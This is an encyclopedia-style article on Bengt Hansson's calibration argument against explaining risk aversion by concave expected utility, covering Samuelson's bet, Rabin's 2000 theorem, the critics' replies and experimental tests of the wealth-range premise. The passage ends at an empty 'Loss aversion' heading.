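# Bengt Hansson's calibration argument against the expected-utility account of risk aversion

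## How expected-utility theory explained risk aversion before Hansson

Hansson's calibration argument is an objection to the standard account, in decision theory and economics, of why people avoid risk. Bengt Hansson, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, set it out in a 1979 manuscript and published it in 1988. The standard account, which belongs to expected-utility theory, attributes caution about money to the falling value of each further dollar. Hansson found that, on this account, someone who is modestly cautious about a few dollars at every level of wealth would have to turn down large gambles that almost anyone would take. A calibration argument tests a theory in this way, by deriving what a choice over small stakes implies for large ones under the theory. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem to similar effect in 2000, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has used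 such results to support a theory that treats attitudes to risk separately from the value of money.

### Expected utility and concave utility

Decision theorists describe a choice under risk as a choice among gambles, a gamble being a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Driving to work is a gamble in this sense, and so is picking a pension plan. To find the expected utility of a gamble, one gives each outcome a utility, a number standing for its desirability, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products:

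EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

According to the theory, a rational person prefers whichever gamble has the higher total.

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses a choice between $50 for certain and a fair coin-flip between $0 and $100. The coin-flip also pays $50 on average. Someone who strictly prefers the certain $50 is therefore risk-averse: she prefers a sure amount to a gamble whose average payoff is the same or somewhat higher. If she maximises expected utility, it follows that

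u($50) > ½u($0) + ½u($100)

and, after doubling both sides and rearranging,

u($50) − u($0) > u($100) − u($50).

If a person prefers a certain $50 to a coin-flip for $100 or nothing, the first $50 must add more utility for her than the second. If she has the same preference whatever the sums, the graph of her utility flattens as money increases. Mathematicians call this shape concave, meaning that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Conversely, a person with concave utility never prefers a gamble to its average payoff in cash, which follows from Jensen's inequality (1906). Within the theory, then, risk aversion is concave utility, because the coin fixes the probabilities and only the utilities can vary. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of her money gets an expected utility of 5 from the coin-flip and a utility of about 7.07 from the certain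 $50, and she would swap the coin-flip for any sure sum above $25.

A concave curve may bend more sharply at some levels of wealth than at others, so the same person can refuse a bet when poor and take it when rich. One family of curves removes this variation:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

The positive number a determines how cautious the person is. Suppose her wealth is w and someone offers her a gamble with payoff X. Her utility afterwards is 1 − e^(−aw)·e^(−aX), and the factor e^(−aw) is the same whether she plays or not. She therefore accepts exactly when the average of e^(−aX) is below 1, whatever her wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion because the measure −u″/u′, which John Pratt used in 1964 to compare the bend of a utility curve with its slope, equals a everywhere on this curve. Utility also approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so even an unlimited prize can add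 only a limited amount of utility.

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) reports Kenneth Arrow's 1971 result that an expected-utility maximiser with a differentiable utility function will always take a sufficiently small stake in any bet with a positive average payoff. A differentiable function has a definite slope at every point, and so no corners. The result holds because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and a person with straight-line utility cares only about average payoffs. If a bet X is shrunk to a fraction t of its size, its favourable average adds about t·u′(w)·E(X) to expected utility, where w is the person's wealth. This gain shrinks in proportion to t, while the loss from the curve's bend shrinks much faster, in proportion to t².

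Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* illustrates the result with a person who has $100 and square-root utility. She is offered an even chance of losing it all or winning $200. She declines, because playing has an expected utility of 8.66 and declining has a utility of 10. If the stakes are cut to a hundredth, an even chance of losing $1 or winning $2, the expected utility of playing rises to about 10.02, so she plays. Arrow's result does not specify how small "sufficiently small" is.

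### What utility measures

Buchak describes two people who both take the $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for anything more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. An expected-utility theorist has to give both of them a concave utility function, which may misdescribe Bob.

On a realist reading of utility it is, because utility then measures how much a person wants the various outcomes, independently of her choices among gambles, and Bob's desire for money rises linearly with the amount. On the constructivist reading, which Buchak takes to be more widespread among contemporary philosophers, utility is only a summary of preferences. It is whatever quantity a person's choices can be represented as maximising on average, so what Bob reports about his enjoyment of money need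 not bear on his utility.

The constructivist reading owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, such as transitivity (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C), then there is a utility function whose expected value those preferences maximise. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, uses fruit to illustrate how utility is measured. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit chooses between a banana for certain and a gamble that yields either an apple or a citrus fruit. The chance of the apple is raised until she is indifferent. If that happens at 75%, the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from the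 citrus fruit's to the apple's.

Economists could welcome this procedure, since many distrusted claims about attitudes that they could not restate as claims about choices. But it measures desire through willingness to gamble. A person who is very fond of bananas will accept the gamble only if the chance of the apple is high, and so will a person who is only moderately fond of them but dislikes taking chances, so the procedure assigns both the same number.

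The philosopher John Watkins objected to this in 1977. Stefánsson credits Watkins, and later Hansson and Buchak, with the complaint that two people can value every outcome alike, agree on all the probabilities, and still differ over a bet because they have different gambling temperaments. Both might insist that each extra pound is worth the same to them, but one eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100 while the other turns it down. On the realist reading, the theory cannot account for such a pair. It does not distinguish how much people want things from how cautious they are in pursuing them.

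Harsanyi (1977), in *On the Rationale of the Bayesian Approach*, answered Watkins in the same volume, remarking impatiently that Watkins wrote as though he did not know the basic literature. Economists usually reply that the theory is meant to represent and predict choices, not to describe what goes on in people's heads. Stefánsson traces this reply to Harsanyi and to Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. On this view, if a concave curve reproduces a cautious person's choices, it does not matter that the curve mixes two psychological attitudes. Stefánsson points out that economists who reply this way can no longer explain a choice by its expected utility, or recommend an option because its expected utility is highest, since both require utilities that exist before the choice.

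The economists' reply is nevertheless strong against Watkins's own example, because Alice and Bob make the same choice and that choice alone cannot distinguish them. But the reply depends on whether the curve still fits when further choices are considered. Buchak makes this point against the constructivist, arguing that a theorist who is wrong about a person's reasons can still describe an isolated preference, but will then attribute to her other preferences that she does not have. An objection based on choices would therefore need an answer on either reading of utility.

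### Samuelson's colleague

The material for such an objection had been in print since 1963, though Samuelson drew a different conclusion from it. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defining a coward as someone who refuses to bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson corrected the definition to someone who refuses a *sufficiently small* bet of that kind, which is an informal version of Arrow's result. Years later, with the exchange in mind, Samuelson offered some lunch companions a bet on one coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The stakes were not trivial, since American consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, as Whelan (2024) notes in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*.

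One colleague declined the bet because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would play if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that over a hundred he was virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds. The hundred bets pay $5,000 on average, and he needs only 34 wins to make a profit. Rabin puts the chance of losing any money at 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 at 1 in 62,000.

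Samuelson proved that no expected-utility maximiser can hold this pair of preferences if she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth within a certain range. She must then also refuse any sequence of such independent bets that keeps her inside the range. An assumption that a person would make the same small-stakes choice at all wealth levels, or over a wide range of them, is a wealth-range premise. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson calculates that the range for the colleague covers every wealth level the first 99 bets could lead to, from $9,900 below his current wealth to $19,800 above it.

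Samuelson's proof goes by induction. Accepting two bets amounts to accepting one, which is unwise, and then facing a decision about a second, which is unwise too; the same reasoning extends from two bets to three and so on up. Buchak objected that a person who knows more bets are coming might have reason to accept the first. Stefánsson avoids the difficulty by beginning at the other end. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the colleague's wealth will lie in the range where he prefers not to add another, so he must like a package of 99 better than a package of 100. By the same argument he likes 98 better than 99, and the chain runs down to no bets at all. In symbols, if Sₙ is the total result of n bets,

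E[u(w + S₁₀₀)] < E[u(w + S₉₉)] < … < E[u(w + S₁)] < u(w).

Each step relies on a dominance principle, which says that if a person would rather not add the bet to a package whatever the package's result, she prefers the package without the bet. Expected-utility theory entails this principle. Stefánsson argues that those who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to reject the principle.

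Samuelson granted that the colleague was partly right. Insurers make risk tolerable by dividing it among many owners, which adding more ships does not do. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, each risking $1 to win $2. At small enough stakes a favourable bet raises expected utility, so the theorem applies in reverse and supports taking the whole series.

Samuelson warned in a footnote that if the wealth-range premise is false, a long sequence might be acceptable after all. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting long runs of individually unacceptable good bets is consistent with expected-utility theory and quite usual. For example, suppose each dollar above a person's present wealth adds 1 unit of utility and each dollar below it takes away 2.5. This utility function is concave, with a corner at her present wealth. One of Samuelson's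 bets is worth ½(200) − ½(250) = −25 to her, so she refuses it. Two of them together are worth ¼(400) + ½(100) − ¼(500) = +25, so she accepts. The premise fails here because she would take the single bet if she were $100 richer. She would make the same choices if the corner were slightly rounded.

According to Hammarlid's *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (2002), Ross also found that only linear utility functions and exponential ones, which have constant absolute risk aversion, lead a person to reject exactly the same gambles at all wealth levels. This result is less damaging to Samuelson than it sounds, because his theorem requires only the refusal of one particular bet across a limited range of wealth, which many other utility functions allow.

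The utility curves that economists ordinarily use do not help the colleague much either. On most of them, caution declines as wealth grows, and Whelan shows that for people of this type extra bets can make an offer less attractive. With u(w) = −1/w, a person accepts one of Samuelson's bets once she has $401 but needs $1,103 before she accepts eleven. The second figure mostly reflects the danger of ruin, since eleven losses would leave her with $3. The first matters more for the colleague's case, because anyone with that curve and a few thousand dollars would accept the single bet, so the curve cannot describe a professor who turns it down. Ross's way out requires that the colleague's refusal depended on how much wealth he happened to have that day. Stefánsson suggests that readers who share the colleague's preferences ask themselves whether their answer would change if they had paid $10,000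 less, or $20,000 more, off the mortgage. For most people it surely would not.

If the premise holds and the colleague's utility function has constant absolute risk aversion a, he refuses the single bet when ½e^(100a) + ½e^(−200a) is greater than 1, which requires e^(100a) to be greater than about 1.618. A dollar must therefore be worth at least 1.618 times as much to him for every $100 by which he is poorer. If he were $10,000 poorer, he would have to value a dollar 1.618^100 times as much, or roughly 800 billion billion times, which is the figure Rabin gives.

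Samuelson thought his colleague had mistakenly treated a tiny probability as if it were zero. Rabin replies that a 1 in 62,000 chance of losses this size is negligible, and that it counts for so much in the calculation only because the theory assigns such an enormous value to the lost dollars. On this view, the colleague's preferences were sensible and concave utility was the wrong explanation for them. Rabin remarks that economists could have drawn that conclusion from Samuelson's paper but did not. Hansson's own example, a choice between $7 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $21, is Samuelson's bet at 7% of the size.

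## Hansson's argument, from the 1979 manuscript to the 1988 chapter

Hansson (1988), in *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement*, begins with a conversation between a gambler and a decision analyst. The gambler wants a copy of the new "Speculator's Almanack", and the analyst offers him a choice between one copy for sure and an even chance of two copies or none. The gambler takes the one copy, and does so again when the analyst raises the prize to three. Since the gamble now yields 1½ copies on average, the analyst concludes that the gambler is averse to risk. The gambler protests that he has "a temperament for taking risks" and that this has nothing to do with his choice, because a second or third copy of a book is of no use to him.

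The gambler is risk averse by the usual definition, as the analyst says, but the analyst is wrong to treat that definition as a description of the gambler's character. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) say that the gambler, a professional, has trained himself to be neutral towards risk. He sees an even chance of a real loss, with no real gain to offset it. They suggest imagining that the book has sentimental value but little market value, since otherwise he could sell the spare copies.

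Watkins gave the opposite example, a person who values each pound equally but refuses a fair bet because of his temperament. Hansson's gambler likes risk but refuses because of how he values the prizes.

### Conjoint measurement

Conjoint measurement means measuring two or more factors together from an ordering of their combined effects. Suppose people can rank summer days by discomfort, which depends on heat and humidity, but have no scale for what either contributes. If the ranking is regular enough, an investigator can work out how many degrees of heat make up for a given drop in humidity and use such trade-offs to build a scale for each factor. A single comparison between a hot, dry day and a mild, damp one gives very little information about either scale. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out conditions for building such scales in 1964.

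The gambler's choice is a single comparison of this kind. Let v be the value he places on a number of copies, with v(0) = 0, and let π be the weight he gives to the better result of an even chance. He prefers one copy to the gamble on three, so

v(1) > π·v(3).

If π is ½, as expected-utility theory requires, three copies must be worth less than twice as much to him as one. If he values every copy equally, v(3) is three times v(1), and π must be below ⅓. His choice does not determine which is true. The natural reading of Hansson's title is that risk aversion generally has this structure, with choices among gambles revealing the value of the outcomes and the attitude to risk only in combination. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure gets a definite answer by setting π equal to the probability, so v has to account for everything else that affects the choice.

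Decision theorists often reply that people cannot tell by introspection how much they value outcomes apart from their willingness to gamble for them. Stefánsson and Bradley think this misses the point, because the gambler can know that the uselessness of a second copy was his reason without knowing exactly how much that copy is worth to him. But they concede that the objection needs a way to measure utility that does not presuppose von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Without one, they write, Watkins's and Hansson's complaints "can be regarded as literally meaningless".

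Further choices can supply such a measure, provided the weight π stays the same from one even-chance gamble to the next. Suppose a woman is indifferent between an even chance of $0 or $60 and an even chance of $10 or $40. Suppose she is also indifferent between an even chance of $0 or $85 and an even chance of $10 or $60. Both times, raising the worse result from $0 to $10 makes up exactly for a cut in the better one. Therefore

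π[v(60) − v(40)] = (1 − π)[v(10) − v(0)] = π[v(85) − v(60)],

and the step from $40 to $60 is worth as much to her as the step from $60 to $85, whatever π may be. Her money has diminishing value, and the investigator has found this out without assuming anything about her caution. A choice between a gamble and a sure sum can then fix π.

The method requires a theory that allows a separate weight. Stefánsson and Bradley name several theories that could be used to measure utility, and they prefer to extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that people can have desires about chances themselves. A constructivist has little reason to follow them from the dialogue alone, since a concave curve reproduces the gambler's choices.

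### The manuscript in Lund

Hansson (1975) discussed expected-utility theory in general in *The appropriateness of the expected utility model*, four years before the 1979 manuscript. In 1981 he published "The Decision Game — the Conceptualisation of Risk and Utility" in a Viennese volume on ethics. Two Lund philosophers, Gärdenfors and Sahlin, published the 1979 manuscript in their anthology *Decision, probability, and utility*. They put it in the part on how to conceive of probability and utility, rather than the one on questionable rules of rationality, where Allais' paradox appears.

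Peter Gärdenfors had already used the manuscript, years before the anthology appeared, in a Swedish article, *Rationalitet och trygghet* ("Rationality and Security"). He was answering Tännsjö (1981), who held that questions about the rationality of particular decisions under risk are not genuine problems. Gärdenfors thought these questions looked hopeless because the usual description of a decision leaves out how secure an option is, which most people care about. The safest way to travel from Ystad, in the far south of Sweden, to Haparanda, in the far north, is to walk, though hardly anyone does. Yet people buy insurance knowing that the premium exceeds their expected loss. According to Gärdenfors, economists had tried to build such behaviour into the classical theory of utility and had failed to explain it, and he referred readers to Hansson's manuscript for a clarifying criticism.

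He proposed no longer trying to combine expected value and security in a single measure. Instead, a person first chooses the level of security she wants, then takes the option with the highest expected value among those that reach it. On this account, what Tännsjö regarded as differences of temperament are mostly differences in the level of security people aim for. Irrationality shows up across several decisions, as in Gärdenfors's example of someone who wears both belt and braces for fear of losing his trousers and then walks a tightrope over Niagara Falls.

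Gärdenfors said the rule was probably simplified, and it gives poor results in some cases. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and must choose between a sure $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21. If she insists on gaining at least $7, she refuses the gamble, but she must also refuse a 99% chance of a million dollars when the remaining 1% would bring her nothing. If she is willing to risk ending up with nothing, she takes the gamble, since its expected value is $10.50. No security level makes her decline the chance at $21 and accept the chance at a million. The rule has this defect because Gärdenfors tied felt risk to the worst outcome, largely without regard to its probability. His article is therefore better evidence of how a colleague understood Hansson's criticism than of what should replace the standard theory.

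### Seven dollars for sure

The choice with dollars is harder for a constructivist to answer. In Rabin's report of the example, a person with constant absolute risk aversion is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $21. Hansson noted that this person prefers the $7 to any lottery with less than a 40% chance of a gain, however large the gain. Rabin does not give the derivation, so the one below is a reconstruction, and Hansson may have reached the result differently.

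Let w be the person's wealth, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the utilities she gets from the first, second and third $7 added to it. Her indifference means that

u(w + 7) = ½u(w) + ½u(w + 21).

Subtracting u(w) from both sides gives d₁ = ½(d₁ + d₂ + d₃), and so

d₁ = d₂ + d₃.

The first $7 is worth as much to her as the next $14. She would be just as indifferent if she were $7 richer, so d₂ = d₃ + d₄. The same holds at every later step, so dₙ = dₙ₊₁ + dₙ₊₂. This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers run backwards, and once the utilities of the first two steps are fixed, subtraction gives all the others. If the first step has a utility of 1, three choices for the second give these results.

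| Step of $7 | d₂ = 0.600 | d₂ = 0.618 | d₂ = 0.650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.650 |
| 3rd | 0.400 | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| 4th | 0.200 | 0.236 | 0.300 |
| 5th | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 6th | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 7th | 0.200 | 0.056 | −0.200 |
| 8th | −0.200 | 0.034 | 0.450 |

In the outer columns, some extra money is soon worth nothing or less than nothing. Only one starting value avoids this. If each step is x times the one before, the rule requires 1 = x + x², so x is either (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, or −(√5 + 1)/2, about −1.618. Every sequence that obeys the rule is a sum of multiples of these two patterns. The second pattern grows in size by about 61.8% at each step and changes sign each time, so including any amount of it eventually makes some step negative. If more money is always better, the second pattern must be absent, and each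 $7 is worth about 0.618 times the $7 before it.

The utility of all the money she could ever gain is then a finite sum:

d₁(1 + 0.618 + 0.618² + …) = d₁/(1 − 0.618) ≈ 2.618·d₁.

The first $7 therefore accounts for 1/2.618, or 38.2%, of all the utility she could still gain. A lottery that offers a chance p of some prize, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of less than p times that total. If p is 38.2% or lower, she prefers a certain $7 to the lottery, however large the prize. She would turn down a 38% chance of a billion dollars, which has an expected value of $380 million.

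The exact threshold is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38197, which Rabin rounds to "less than 40%." For a prize of n steps, she needs a chance of at least 0.382/(1 − 0.618ⁿ).

| Prize | Chance at which she is indifferent to a sure $7 |
|---|---|
| $14 | 61.8% |
| $21 | 50.0% |
| $28 | 44.7% |
| $42 | 40.5% |
| $49 | 39.6% |
| $63 | 38.7% |
| $140 | 38.2% |

She would accept a 40% chance of $49 or a 39% chance of $63. Raising the prize from $140 to a billion dollars lowers the minimum chance she requires by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

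The exponential curve u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax) gives the same answer. Writing k for e^(−7a), and counting money from her present wealth, her indifference becomes

1 − k = ½(1 − k³), or (k − 1)(k² + k − 1) = 0.

The root k = 1 would make a zero and the curve flat, so k is 0.618, and a is about 0.0687 per dollar. The sure $7 has a utility of 1 − k = 0.382, on a curve whose upper limit is 1. With this value of a, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her once she is about $10 richer.

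Expected-utility theory evaluates final wealth, so it makes no difference whether she thinks of the $7 as an offer or as money already in her pocket. Relative to the sure $7, the gamble is an even chance of losing $7 or gaining $14. Samuelson's bet has the same ratio of loss to gain, which is why 1.618 also appears in his colleague's case. On the exponential curve, she would also refuse an even chance of losing $11 or winning any sum, however large.

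She gives up an average gain of $3.50 for certainty, but the absurd result also follows from milder caution, which only lowers the threshold. A person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between $7 and an even chance of $0 or $15 gives up just 50 cents on average. Her a is about 0.0178, and the first $7 provides 11.7% of all the utility she could still gain. She would therefore prefer $7 to an 11% chance of a billion dollars.

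A result like this would be sensible for books. If one copy of the Almanack provides nearly all the satisfaction that any number could, the gambler should refuse even a 90% chance of a thousand copies. Expected-utility theory explains the $7 choice in the same way, by assuming that the person soon has almost no use for more money. Hardly anyone values money like that, and she would show that she doesn't by accepting the 38% chance of a billion dollars. A constructivist cannot dismiss this evidence as introspection, because it is a choice that contradicts the utility curve.

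### What the derivation assumes

The argument derives concave utility rather than assuming it. Her indifference and the premise that more money is always better together imply that each $7 adds less utility than the one before. The premise about money also ensures that every $7 adds some utility. Without it, one could say that a person whose second step is worth 0.600 gains nothing from her sixth $7 and is made worse off by her eighth, but that conclusion would be no more plausible.

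The derivation uses expected utility twice, first to give the even chance a weight of ½ in the small choice, and then to evaluate the large choice with the resulting utility curve. If the better outcome of an even chance had a weight of ⅓ instead, she could be indifferent between the $7 and the gamble while valuing every dollar equally. Later theories of risk take up this option.

The remaining premise is that she is indifferent in the same way at every level of wealth, since each new line of the derivation applies that indifference at a point $7 higher. Collins, in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, points out that near-indifference is the least risk-averse attitude someone can have while refusing a bet at all levels of wealth. If she strictly preferred the $7 at every level, each $7 step would be worth more than the next two together, and the threshold would be above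 38.2%. Indifference over this one gamble, repeated every $7, is enough to produce the same threshold, even if the curve has some other shape between those points. The argument therefore doesn't require constant absolute risk aversion towards gambles in general.

Common utility curves do not meet this condition. With square-root utility, a person is indifferent between the $7 and the gamble only if her total wealth is about 88 cents. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, she is indifferent only if her total wealth is exactly $7. With either curve, she takes the gamble if she has more than that.

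## Rabin's theorem of 2000 and the replies to it

Hansson's $7 example depends on exact indifference at every level of wealth, whereas Rabin's theorem requires only that a person refuse a small bet. The theorem applies to any increasing, concave utility function, but it takes concavity as a premise, which Hansson's derivation does not. Rabin also worked out what follows if the person refuses the bet only over a limited range of wealth. He named Hansson's discussion as the closest forerunner.

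### From an $11 prize to any prize

Suppose a person with wealth w refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If she maximises expected utility, the gain would add no more utility than the loss would remove:

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

On average, then, each dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 of each dollar of the loss. Because her utility is concave, a further dollar at w + 11 is worth no more than the average dollar of the gain, and a further dollar at w − 10 is worth no less than the average dollar of the loss. These two points are $21 apart, so

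u′(w + 11) ≤ (10/11)·u′(w − 10).

If she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, each $21 she gains cuts the value to her of a further dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. These cuts compound, so a further dollar is worth at most 39% as much to her once she is $210 richer, and less than a ten-thousandth as much once she is $2,100 richer.

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple proof of what this implies for large bets. They use stakes of $100 and $110, but the reasoning is the same for $10 and $11. Let a dollar at her present wealth be worth one unit of utility. The first $21 she gains adds at most 21 units, the next $21 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so no gain can add more than

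21(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231 units.

In the other direction, each $21 she loses costs at least 11/10 as much utility as the $21 before. Eight such steps, or $168, cost at least

21(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 240 units.

She must therefore refuse a bet with even chances of losing $168 and winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter bounds reduce the loss to $100. The table lists some of his other results, all for even-chance bets.

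| Small bet she refuses | Where she refuses it | Her wealth | Large bet she must also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $100 / gain $110 | everywhere | any | lose $1,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,050 | everywhere | any | lose $20,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | $290,000 | lose $1,000 / gain $718,190 |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | $290,000 | lose $2,000 / gain $12 million |
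| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | $290,000 | lose $20,000 / gain $160 billion |
| lose $100 / gain $105 | below $350,000 | $340,000 | lose $4,000 / gain $635,670 |

In the last four rows, she can have any attitude to risk above the limit except seeking it, so her utility there could be a straight line. But an extra dollar at $300,000 is worth at most about 1.1% of what it is worth to her at $290,000, so only an enormous prize above the limit can make up for a moderate loss.

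The statistician Andrew Gelman had published a similar result in 1998 as a classroom demonstration, without knowing of Hansson's. He restates it in a blog post, *Loss aversion etc*. In his example, a person is indifferent between x + $10 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of x + $20 and a 45% chance of x, whatever x is. The arithmetic is easier than in Hansson's example because the gamble covers only two steps of $10. Each additional $10 must be worth 9/11 as much to her as the $10 before it, so she prefers a sure $35 to an even chance of a billion dollars. In a 2014 post, *It’s as if you went into a bathroom in a bar*, Gelman replied to a reader who had told him that a Swedish philosopher proved the result ten years before he did. Gelman wrote that he had assumed the general point was common knowledge.

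### Doubts about the wealth-range premise

Gelman calls the wealth-range premise "translation invariance" and considers it the key assumption in Rabin's argument. Several defenders of expected utility reject it.

Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, point out that a person who refuses a bet over a range of wealth must have at least a certain degree of risk aversion. They compare this minimum with empirical estimates and find that the paradox arises only for values outside the estimated range. Such estimates usually concern relative risk aversion, which is −u″/u′ multiplied by wealth. A person who refuses the $100/$110 bet must have a −u″/u′ of about 0.0009 per dollar. At a wealth of $300,000, her relative risk aversion would then be about 270, whereas economists' estimates are usually in single figures. Someone with logarithmic utility,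 whose relative risk aversion is always 1, refuses the bet only if she has less than $1,100.

Rabin and these critics both accept the theorem. They also agree that expected-utility theory makes people almost neutral towards risk when stakes are small, so an expected-utility maximiser with ordinary caution and ordinary savings takes the bet. They differ over whether people with savings in fact refuse such bets.

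Safra and Segal (2006) argue in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that the defence is less convincing if a narrow range is enough for the calibration argument, and they show that less than $40,000 is enough. Suppose a person refuses the $100/$110 bet throughout a range of $20,000. At the bottom of the range, she must refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. She must also refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million. If the range is $30,000, then at the top of it she must refuse a gamble with a 1,699 in 1,700 chance of winning $1 million and a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing $30,000.

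These results weaken quickly as the refused small bet becomes less favorable. If a person refuses to risk $100 for an even chance of $101 at every level of wealth within a $20,000 range, then at the bottom of that range they will also refuse to risk $79,637 for an even chance of $200,000, as many people would. Narrowing the range also does not lower the figure of 270. It answers only the claim that people become less cautious as they get richer.

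Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, considers one person choosing at one time. That person's utility function represents his present preferences, including those about what to do if he were richer. Armendt might refuse the $100/$110 bet today, but he judges that he would take it if he had $100,000 more. He can hold this view even while expecting that wealth would change his preferences and lead him to refuse. So evidence that rich people refuse small bets does not show what his utility function looks like now. He suspects that Rabin's limited ranges also include levels of wealth at which he would accept. He does not claim that concave utility explains all risk aversion.

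Safra and Segal's figures are harder for Armendt to answer than Rabin's. If he would refuse the bet at every level of wealth from his present one to $20,000 above it, he must refuse the four-cent ticket, whatever he would do if he were $100,000 richer. To avoid this, he has to judge that some gain of $20,000 or less would make him willing to risk $100. Stefánsson's mortgage question, which concerned sums of this size, suggests that most people would not judge that way.

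### Tests of the premise

In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001, revised 2002), Cox and Sadiraj noted that nobody could test Rabin's premise directly over the ranges he used, because an experimenter cannot vary a person's wealth up to $300,000. An experimenter could compare people of different wealth, but their choices may differ because of temperament rather than wealth.

Cox and Sadiraj later proposed a way round the problem. An experimenter repeatedly offers one person a choice between a sure sum w and an even chance of slightly less or slightly more than w, using a different value of w each time. If the person adds the experimental money to her other wealth, as the standard theory assumes, each value of w puts her at a different level of wealth.

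Cox, Sadiraj, Vogt and Dasgupta used this design in 2013 with very large sums. They could offer these because an arrangement with a casino gave each choice only a small chance of being real. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) summarise the results in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*. Most of the 41 German students preferred w to an even chance of w − 100 or w + 110 euros, for values of w from €3,000 to €110,000. Most of the 30 students in an Indian group preferred w to an even chance of w − 20 or w + 30 rupees, for values of w from 100 to 6,000 rupees, when 50 rupees was a day's pay for them. Because these are majorities at each value of w, they do not show that any one student refused the gamble at every value, but they are the closest there is to direct evidence of refusal over a wide range.

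Other students behaved differently. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory*, report that a large sample of American college students "strikingly rejected" the premise. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that a large sample of Danish adults did not reject it, and they call the Danes the more interesting population.

Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, describe a test of this kind on 220 Danish adults. Each made six choices, and the same person might consider a gamble between losing 160 kroner and gaining 180 with w at 300 kroner (about $45) and again at 2,700 kroner (about $406). Their caution did not decline significantly as w rose. This range is far narrower than Rabin's or Safra and Segal's, but by Rabin's reasoning, someone who refused the gamble throughout it would value money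 less than half as much after becoming about $360 richer, which would be strange. Each additional 340 kroner would cut the value of a further krone to at most 8/9 of what it had been.

### Income or final wealth

The Danish researchers also had confidential government records of each participant's wealth, so they could test whether people add their winnings to their wealth at all. They analysed 60 choices by each of 442 adults, whose average net wealth was a little over 3 million kroner, or about $463,000. The participants chose as if their wealth were about 19 kroner, or about $3. When Andersen and colleagues analysed the participants individually, they found nobody who fully combined the prizes with personal wealth.

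Cox and Sadiraj had already argued that expected-utility theory does not require people to do so. The axioms concern preferences among gambles over "prizes", and they leave open whether a prize is a person's final wealth or the income she receives from the gamble. Rabin's theorem applies only if it is final wealth. As a counterexample, Cox and Sadiraj use a concave utility function for an income of y dollars:

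μ(y) = y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.1 + 0.9y if y is less than 1.

A person with this function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth, because she would need a gain of about $149 to accept. She accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412, and of losing $20,000 or gaining $53,470. None of these choices is absurd, because the curve starts again from zero income each time she gets richer, so its curvature near zero does not accumulate.

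Bleichrodt and colleagues reply that "utility of income" is another name for reference dependence, the view that people evaluate changes from a reference point. They treat this as a departure from expected utility. Ariel Rubinstein would extend the term "expected utility" to cover it, so the disagreement is partly about words. But a utility function for income does not support the explanation Hansson attacked, because under Cox and Sadiraj's function a person is just as cautious about $100 after inheriting a million dollars as before.

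The income model also depends on what counts as income. Suppose a person prefers x dollars for certain to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. Cox and Sadiraj prove that if all of x is income, she must prefer $6,000 for certain to a bet with even chances of $4,000 and any larger sum, however large. In their earlier paper, they avoided this result by counting x as part of her wealth, as if she had received it before being offered the bet. The money is the same either way, so a theory in which her choice depends on how it is described needs an account of how people set their reference points.

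### Loss aversion

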